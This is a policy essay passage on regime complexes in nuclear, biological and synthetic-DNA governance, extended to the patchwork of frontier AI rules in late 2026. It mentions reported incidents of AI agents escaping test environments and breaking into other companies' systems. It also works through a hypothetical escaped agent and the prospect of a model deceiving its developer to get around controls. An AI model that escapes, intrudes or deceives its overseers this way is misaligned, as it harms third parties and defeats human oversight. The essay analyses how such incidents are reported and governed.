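There are still so few rules on synthetic DNA that they seldom conflict. By contrast, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2023), in *The instability of the nuclear nonproliferation regime complex*, counts more than 50 international institutions that deal with nuclear weapons, up from a handful in the 1970s. Some of these help each other. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on enrichment sales, for example, gives buyers a reason to accept the Additional Protocol. Others have clashed, as when the same group waived its rules for India. Wunderlich and Senn (2025), in *The many moving pieces of nuclear order*, acknowledge that scholars still know little about how the layers work together in practice, and existing theories reach opposite conclusions.

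### Why institutions might sort themselves out

The more hopeful theory concerns governments that belong to several institutions at once. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in *A Theory of Emerging Order within Institutional Complexes* (2014) that such a government may prefer one institution's rule to another's, but also wants to be able to obey both. It therefore takes the other institution into account when it bargains in each. Over the years the institutions take on separate tasks, although nobody planned the division.

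Gehring and Faude tested this on two bitter disputes, over trade in genetically modified crops and over patents on medicines. In the medicines dispute, patent rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) threatened to keep cheap drugs from poor countries. WTO members declared in 2001 that patents should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and in 2003 they let manufacturers export generic copies to countries that could not make their own. Gehring and Faude concluded that a division of labour had emerged in both fields, even though the governments still had conflicting interests.

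An institution can also defer to another by accepting its rules. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, looked for signs of this in more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. The Security Council, for example, accepts counterterrorism rules from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to divide up the work. The number of major powers in each organisation also helped to predict deference, so the resulting order may suit the strongest members best.

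Neither study dealt with weapons, though counterterrorism is a closely related subject. Gehring and Faude's mechanism also depends on members that the institutions share. All 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group belong to the NPT, but more than 140 parties to the NPT are outside the group. The exporters can reconcile the two sets of rules to their own satisfaction, but the importers who see a conflict do not belong to the group that writes the stricter rules.

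In *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (2023), C. Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt try to explain when order is likely. They argue that hierarchy leaves a dissatisfied government little to gain by taking its case elsewhere, and that differentiation reduces opportunities for forum shopping. They call a complex with both features integrated and one with neither fragmented, and they expect governments to adjust their policies more in an integrated complex.

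Henning and Pratt also expect many complexes to become more orderly over time, as competing institutions specialise or defer to one another. Companion studies covered eight complexes, in fields as different as education and emergency lending to governments, and Henning and Pratt found the results largely consistent with their framework. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who wrote the study of nuclear weapons, agrees with them about the effects of hierarchy and differentiation but thinks the nuclear complex has been losing both.

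### How one workaround may lead to the next

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's account, institutions start to undercut one another when governments cannot get a new rule from the main institution and make it in another. The main institution then loses authority. Governments that dislike the new rule may be too weak to found an institution of their own, so they block decisions in the main one, which gives the first group another reason to go elsewhere. She calls this a reactive sequence and argues that each round makes the next more likely, though never certain.

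The nuclear regime complex was fairly orderly at first. In the early 1970s the NPT was the main authority, the IAEA inspected on its behalf, and treaties banning nuclear weapons from Latin America and from space reinforced it.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, set up an advisory group of experts from ten countries to improve inspections. But the agency could not control exporters. France, which was outside the NPT, had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany was supplying sensitive technology to Brazil. The exporters therefore wrote guidelines in the Nuclear Suppliers Group that went beyond what the treaty required. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks the damage became apparent only later, when importers came to see the guidelines as a breach of their right to peaceful technology.

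The end of the Cold War at first brought the institutions closer together. France, China and South Africa joined the NPT, and the IAEA began the work that led to the Additional Protocol. But once inspectors discovered what Iraq had bought abroad, the exporters again tightened their rules through the suppliers' group, where importers could not stop them. In 1995 many states without nuclear weapons used their own leverage, resisting an indefinite extension of the NPT until the nuclear powers promised a test-ban treaty by 1996 and negotiations to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

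Governments never began serious negotiations on that production ban. Pakistan opposed them, partly because it thought the suppliers' group discriminated against it. China would accept them only alongside talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused to hold. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, this deadlock shows how parallel institutions make package deals harder, because each part of a package needs the consent of a different group of states.

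The third round followed the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed making the exporters' controls binding on all NPT parties by treaty. The United States had already started the Proliferation Security Initiative, and within months it also obtained Resolution 1540 and an agreement among the G8 countries to limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. At the NPT's review conferences, states without nuclear weapons refused new inspection duties. The suppliers waived their rule for India in 2008 and tightened their guidelines for others in 2011. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni regards the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as a sign that the process had become largely self-sustaining, because long-standing divisions produced the treaty without a sudden outside event.

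She names three conditions that would make such a sequence less likely: the complex has a strong focal institution, all the important states belong to it, and it can change its rules. The NPT has nearly universal membership but fails the last two conditions, because it cannot admit India as a nuclear power and is very hard to amend. The world trade agreement of 1947, by contrast, let its members form regional trade blocs under certain rules, so governments that wanted closer arrangements had less need for a rival institution.

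The complex also needs agencies that can act on their own, for instance by interpreting old rules in new ways or settling conflicts between institutions. And the leading states need to want similar things after a shock, as the United States and Russia did for a few years after 1990. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concedes that the agencies' independence hardly changed across her three periods, so nuclear history can't be used to test whether that independence is necessary.

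### Whether the nuclear record got worse

A weakness of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study is its reliance on historical narrative to measure both conflict and compliance. She does not count contradictory rules or score each state's compliance each year. A new institution can therefore be treated as both a result of fragmentation and evidence of it. Putting events in order helps, since a cause has to precede its effect, but another researcher could choose different events.

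The NPT's review conferences offer a rough check on her claim of growing conflict. The parties agreed on a final document in 1975, failed in 1980, agreed in 1985 and failed in 1990. In 1995 they extended the treaty but could not agree on a review of how it was working. They agreed in 2000, failed in 2005, and agreed on a 64-point action plan in 2010, two years after the India waiver. They have failed every time since 2015. If conflict had been reinforcing itself since 1974, agreement should have declined more steadily.

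Weapons outcomes did not worsen as institutions grew either. Six states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1967. Four more have done so in the nearly sixty years since, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. *The End of Inhibition* (Bell et al., 2023) credits American policy, including the institutions it built, with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but argues that this policy is becoming less effective.

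*Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow 2015) reports that the share of NPT members with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force also rose, from 55% in 1995 to 87% in 2010. This bears directly on policy adjustment, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni says declined. But it is a generous measure of adjustment, because many of the latecomers were small countries with little or nothing to inspect.

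Some of her evidence for lower compliance can be read the opposite way. She cites the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, but neither country had joined the NPT, and both had their rivalry to consider. She also says that the United States, Russia and China went back on promises to curb testing. The United States and China have not ratified the test-ban treaty, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, but none of the three is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996. Australia rescued that treaty with a workaround, taking the text to the UN General Assembly after the negotiating conference in Geneva had deadlocked.

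Her example of failed package deals is also doubtful. The same conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus, handled both the ban on producing nuclear material and the talks on space weapons. China's insistence on linking them helped cause the deadlock, so combining issues in one institution did not solve the problem there.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni could answer that the end of the Cold War accounts for most of the fall in warheads and that institutional damage takes time to show. The loss of New START and of most inspections in Iran would fit that reply. But a theory that allows effects to appear decades after their cause is hard to refute, and both losses are more immediately explained by the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

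According to Kaplow, overlap has a benefit because several treaties of increasing strictness show how strict a commitment a government will accept, while a single treaty shows only whether it will accept that treaty's terms. NPT members could choose among seven combinations of inspection arrangements, from no agreement to full safeguards with an Additional Protocol. Kaplow found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities if the agreements they had joined suggested support for nonproliferation. Overlap can therefore lead governments to punish similar breaches differently, although the finding rests on a small number of cases because very few states have pursued nuclear weapons.

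### Great powers as an alternative explanation

Relations between the great powers might explain the pattern without reference to institutional design. *Reflections on complexity* describes the United States and Russia, increasingly joined by China, as the main creators, guardians and disruptors of the nuclear order. Much of the chronology fits this explanation. The NPT took shape as relations between the superpowers were improving, its institutions grew stronger when Washington and Moscow were on good terms in the early 1990s, and cooperation broke down after Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

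Great-power rivalry explains the workarounds much less well. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War. Russia and the United States were on good terms when the group adopted its dual-use list in 1992. Russia also voted for Resolution 1540 and accepted the India waiver. The great powers agreed in each case, and the objections came mostly from states that wanted to import technology or wanted the nuclear powers to disarm.

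American dominance is a stronger alternative explanation. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* finds that American leadership mattered at every stage of the nonproliferation regime's development, according to a review by Sukin (2023). A reviewer in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024) found this compelling but thought Gibbons played down American coercion, which was visible at the 1995 conference. On this view, one powerful government kept choosing whichever forum suited it, and the earlier choices need not have caused the later ones. American power may also be fading. Bell and colleagues point to a worsening balance of power and polarised politics at home.

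But even at the height of its power the United States could not get the NPT amended. It needed workarounds because the treaty was so rigid, and its power explains why they succeeded. This saves part of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's argument. The rest is harder to defend because the NPT has been equally rigid since 1968, so each workaround could be a separate response to the same obstacle. To establish a chain, she would have to show that an earlier workaround made a later one possible or more likely.

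The India waiver is her best case, because it depended on a separate suppliers' group with a rule that its members could suspend. The Proliferation Security Initiative and Resolution 1540 are weaker cases, because governments would probably have done something similar after September 2001 even if no suppliers' group had existed. So the evidence supports one or two links in the chain better than it supports a continuous process.

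*Durable institution under fire* attributes the NPT's success to wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness, and argues that a world with one or two dominant powers helped to sustain all four. If this explanation is correct, a more even distribution of power could weaken the complex even if governments stopped creating rival institutions. But institutional decline is not inevitable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's earlier study of civil aviation, *Ordering global governance complexes* (2022), examined how states can reduce conflict by merging institutions, dissolving them or changing their mandates.

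### What Knopf's comparison found

Studies of the whole complex provide little evidence on whether its separate parts are useful. *Multilateral Cooperation on Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) describes a project that Knopf called the first systematic comparison of cooperation beyond the main weapons treaties. Specialists wrote eleven case studies, on subjects including export controls, threat reduction in Russia, the Proliferation Security Initiative, Resolution 1540, the nuclear summits, and the negotiations with Iran and North Korea. Knopf gave them all the same questions about how each effort began, spread and worked in practice. The project led to a book in 2016.

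Self-interest was the main reason for cooperating. The United States had proposed most of the initiatives, but its pressure worked best where it had leverage and a goal that others accepted. From 1978, for example, it pressed research reactors to stop using highly enriched uranium. It had leverage because it supplied the fuel for many of them. American scientists also worked with the IAEA to show that the change would not ruin a reactor's performance. Between 1978 and 2012, only one new reactor designed for highly enriched uranium was built anywhere.

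In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Scientists from the two countries designed it. According to one workshop participant, the scientists had first come together because they opposed American attempts to isolate their nuclear programmes. The experience of inspecting each other then made it easier for both governments to join the treaty. An institution outside the NPT thus helped bring states into it, the reverse of what Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sequence would suggest.

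The specialists found effectiveness much harder to judge than origins. Knopf had asked them how much cooperation each initiative achieved, whether this produced the intended activity, and whether the activity helped prevent proliferation. They could sometimes answer the first two questions by counting members or dismantled missiles. The third was harder because governments kept interdictions secret, states wrote their own reports on Resolution 1540, and some efforts had more than one aim. The talks with North Korea, for example, failed to stop it from building a bomb, but they may have helped persuade Japan and South Korea not to build their own.

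Knopf nevertheless concluded that proliferation problems would probably have been worse without these initiatives. He admits that this is a thought experiment, though it is a reasonable one for the threat reduction programme, which physically destroyed missiles and submarines. But he judged all the initiatives together, so his conclusion could be true even if several achieved nothing. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had carried out much of the threat reduction work, also supported the project. The project covered only initiatives that got started, so it is less useful for explaining why others never did.

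The participants disagreed about how the layers affected one another. Scott Jones, who studied the export control groups, took India's wish to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a sign that the group's standards had influence. William Potter, a nonproliferation specialist, replied that the exemption for India had badly damaged the regime. Knopf warned that the initiatives could begin to work against one another, and advised governments to discuss how the existing ones fitted together before starting more.

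### Why three layers may protect no better than one

The value of an extra layer depends on what the others miss. Suppose smugglers attempt 1,000 shipments, and each has to get past an export licensing office, a customs inspection and a naval patrol, each of which stops half of what reaches it. If the layers are independent, 500 shipments get past the first, 250 past the second and 125 past the third, so together they stop 87.5%.

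Now suppose all three layers have the same gap because they recognise only goods on a single control list. Half the shipments consist of parts just below the list's limits. The licensing office stops the 500 listed shipments, but customs officers and the navy let the other 500 through because those parts aren't listed either, so the three layers together stop 50%, the same share as one layer alone.

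The general rule is

share stopped = 1 − g₁ × g₂ × g₃

where g₁ is the share of shipments that gets past the first layer, g₂ is the share of those that also gets past the second, and g₃ is the share of the remainder that gets past the third.

| Gaps | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Identical | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

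Overlapping institutions therefore add protection only where their gaps differ. Two layers that each stopped only half would together stop everything if they had no gap in common. This is a practical argument for the differentiation that Henning and Pratt describe, because a second institution that checks different goods or countries adds more than one that repeats the first institution's work.

Overlapping measures tend to have the same gaps. Customs officers and navies often act on intelligence from the same few governments, and countries without export laws are likely to have weak port controls too. Smugglers also look for such places, as Khan's network did in Malaysia and Dubai. Resolution 1540 is meant to close this kind of gap.

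A new layer might also do harm. In the earlier example, three independent layers that each stop 50% together stop 87.5%. Adding a fourth that stops 20% of what is left raises the total to 90% if nothing else changes. But if other governments resent the new layer and cooperate less with the old ones, so that each of these stops only 40%, the total falls to about 83%. A drop from 50% to 46% in each old layer would cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured such losses. They show only that a new arrangement can be worth less than its own results suggest, which is the part of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's argument that holds up best.

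### Conditions for layers that support one another

Six conditions seem to matter most across the nuclear, biological and DNA cases. A focal institution gives the other layers a common standard, and aligned interests make it less likely that governments will use one layer against another. Controls are easier to coordinate when there are few suppliers. Breaches have to be detectable, someone has to fund the people who look for them, and governments have to expect consequences if caught.

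A high score on one condition does not make up for a low score on another. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni observes that the BWC has had less trouble than the NPT defending its position as the main authority, partly because it gives all its parties the same rights. But the BWC has no inspectors, so a complex can be orderly without being effective. The nuclear field has more conflict between its institutions but far more capacity to detect violations.

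Every score in the table is a judgement, followed by the reason for it.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal institution | Medium: most other bodies refer to the NPT, but it is nearly impossible to amend and four nuclear-armed states are outside it | Medium: the BWC is the accepted authority, but one party can block its decisions | Low: no treaty covers sales, and governments write separate guidance |
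| Aligned interests | Medium: most governments oppose new nuclear powers, but they disagree over disarmament, trade and Iran | Low: exporters and importers have argued over trade since the 1990s, and major powers disagree about verification | Medium: large firms and several governments want compulsory screening, but a firm that skips it saves money |
| Few suppliers | Medium: few countries sell reactors or enrichment plants, but many make dual-use parts | Low: many pathogens occur in nature, and many countries make fermenters | Medium: large firms are prominent, but smaller ones and benchtop machines widen the supply |
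| Detectability | High: instruments detect all but very small tests, and inspectors can measure declared material, though hidden centrifuge plants are a serious exception | Low: the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and bacteria regrow quickly | Medium: software can check an order before anyone makes the DNA, but outsiders rarely see whether a firm does so |
| Money and staff | High: the IAEA has a standing corps of inspectors, although the 1540 Committee is short of experts | Low: the BWC has a support staff of about four and roughly $2 million a year | Low: firms pay for their own screening, and new American checks depend on available funds |
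| Consequences for breach | Medium: some states have faced sanctions or attack, but, as Kaplow found, enforcement is selective | Low: the treaty has no penalties of its own, and a permanent member can veto a Security Council inquiry | Low: American buyers may lose federal funding as the new policy takes effect, but most suppliers face no direct penalty |

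## The measures that now govern frontier AI, and the gaps between them

Frontier AI has no central treaty like the NPT or the BWC. Governments and companies have instead produced many partial measures, nearly all of them since 2023. The table describes the main ones as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
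| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, above all those with revenue over $500 million | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Companies that serve the public in China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend the service |
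| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | The parties, from their own reports | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, politically | Nobody | No penalty |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Nobody; the OECD publishes their answers | No penalty |
| White House Accord | Six companies, politically | Auditors whom the companies hire | No formal penalty |
| US-China incident channel | Two governments, politically | Nobody | No penalty |

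### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on frontier AI. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document how they built each model and publish a summary of the data used to train it.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it has the same duties and must show in some other way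 that it meets them.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first requests, headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A simple request is milder than one the Commission makes by formal decision.

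The office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still said the Commission could open an investigation later, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* therefore seems premature in calling this an investigation.

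The main change to the EU rules since October is a ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As a share of turnover, that is more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to manage systemic risk.

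### American states and the federal government

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the strictest European rules but not under California's.

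California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but the company sets the standards in it and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion for one serious failure, while California could fine it $1 million per violation.

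New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also legislated on narrower uses of AI, and since January 2026 has barred employers from using it in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants.

The federal government has opposed many state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements, and in June 2026 he ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that the order came out a day before OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and in the same period as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. In August the White House met the largest companies to clear up confusion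 about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

### China and the Council of Europe

China regulates earlier in a model's life than Europe or California does. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment first. Much of that assessment concerns political content. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad. China also sets the shortest reporting deadline for some incidents. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident, whether or not it involved AI.

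The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to an international AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, but other countries may join the convention, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it was not yet in force at the start of 2026. The convention mainly obliges governments to protect people's rights in their own use of AI. Each government can choose how to deal with the risks from private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence.

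### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One of the original 16, Zhipu, is Chinese.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable because Anthropic faced the same cost problem as a DNA company whose rivals do not screen. But it seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception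 for competition. Nobody has the job of deciding whether the two conflict, and Anthropic faced no formal consequence.

The G7 countries have tried to make such promises more visible. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The answers are easier to compare than separate company documents and, unlike many of the BWC's annual returns, they are all public. But nobody verifies them, which is also true of the BWC returns.

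### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

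The text fills a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), both by law firms, describe four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for attempts to enter systems they should not.
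- An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and corrects any faults.
- An outside auditor checks both.
- A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no authority can enforce it. All four layers also operate inside the company or are paid by it. If a company hides a danger from its auditor, the board committee will probably miss it too, so the layers may miss many of the same dangers.

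The companies initially had no deadlines, but on 3 December they agreed on some with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee "will aim" to hold its first review by the same date. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, and the first board reviews may have little to assess. Still, the deadlines give officials and journalists something definite to ask about, much as the nuclear summits did for governments that had made pledges. The companies did not announce a date for publishing any audit.

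A broken promise could still have legal consequences under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law in the United States, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told the public it had controls that it lacked, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump appointed in October to coordinate federal policy. Baker Botts notes that Ferguson has promised to enforce existing laws strictly but has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors.

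### Institutes, reports and summits

Several bodies produce information about AI without regulating it. Britain set up a national institute in 2023 to test frontier models, and the United States followed. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name, and the two are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers give both institutes access to models by agreement, often before release, but neither institute can order a company to hand over a model or delay its launch. Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of such institutes in 2024 to develop common testing methods, but China is not a member.

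The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects the scientific evidence on AI risks but does not recommend policies. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers to it, and its second edition came out in February 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, a panel of 40 experts, along with an annual dialogue between governments. The panel has a more universal mandate than Bengio's group but covers many of the same topics. Its terms exclude military uses of AI, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members in 2026.

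Governments have also held a series of AI summits, whose emphasis has shifted. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 28 signatories that focused on safety. The 2026 New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and frameworks that allow innovation, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. The Trump administration takes a similar position, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it has rejected what the president calls "globalist regulation".

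### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these bodies gives the United States and China a regular way to discuss AI incidents. The two governments began to set one up in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit in Washington to continue the dialogue, open a communication channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications.

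*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Cold War hotline had a simpler task because both leaders already understood missiles.

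Chinese negotiators seem to have had the same questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to Chinese state television, reported after the September talks that the two sides could make progress on three subjects in November: how to grade AI risks; which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if one side failed to report them; and bringing other countries into the discussion.

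Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement.

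Without a text, it isn't clear what Trump and Xi agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "no major military operation". An officer who let software choose targets in a small raid might break a rule that covered any military decision, but not one that covered only major operations. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but the White House put it in writing.

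The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would lead the first round. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No public account of the 27 November meeting seems to have appeared by early December. It may have taken place quietly, or the governments may have postponed it. There is no public evidence that the two countries have defined an incident or opened the channel.

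Placing the AI dialogue within the trade talks is useful because officials already meet there regularly and both governments want the talks to succeed. But the current trade truce has a deadline in January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI dialogue too.

### One incident through three layers

Most of these layers deal with accidents in some way, so serious incident reporting shows how they fit together. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own), and the agent escapes onto the internet, breaks into a French company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt. The rules differ on whether the developer has to report this.

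The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which the developer has five days to report. The developer would report to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities.

The developer could object that the Act does not apply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the exemption covered the agent incidents of summer 2026. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. That reading fits the law's purpose, but no court has ruled on it.

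California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in by a model that injured no one would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that an agent that exploited a software flaw had not deceived anyone.

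Under the White House Accord, the internal team should find and correct the fault, and the auditor and board committee should later review what happened. The published terms do not require the company to tell the government, the French company or the public.

| Event | EU law and code | California | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's servers; nobody is hurt | Five days, if the Act applies | Probably no report | Internal review |
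| Thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work; nobody is hurt | Five days | No report | Internal review |
| Loss of control over a model causes a death | Ten days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Internal review |

The three layers overlap most when someone dies. The deadlines in that case are compatible, because a developer that meets the shorter one also meets the longer one. Overlap mostly adds paperwork, since the definitions and recipients differ. Events that no layer covers are a more serious problem. For example, a break-in during a test may fall outside the European rule because of when it happened and outside the Californian rule because nobody was hurt.

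European experience so far suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough either. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had filed reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and had to ask how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had also found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

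The reports that are filed may also not reach the governments that need them. California's emergency office is allowed to pass its reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. No federal AI law requires developers to report to Washington. Even with an agreed channel for warning Beijing, the White House might first learn from Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power company.

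### Whether these measures form an order

Frontier AI has no focal institution. The EU comes closest, because its law applies to every major developer that sells in Europe and carries the largest penalties. But other governments do not treat it as the main authority, and the current American administration rejects any international authority. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the United States is particularly well positioned to help shape global governance. It cites the federal government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, which the EU's AI Office cannot easily match. The UN has the widest membership, but its AI measures consist only of a panel and a dialogue.

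Some jurisdictions have a clear order of precedence among their own AI rules, but there is hardly any between jurisdictions. In Europe, the AI Act ranks above the code of practice. In the United States, even the order of federal and state rules is in dispute, because the federal government is trying to remove state laws without having replaced them. California is more willing to defer, and its SB 53 lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead of the one it requires, but Congress has not written such a rule.

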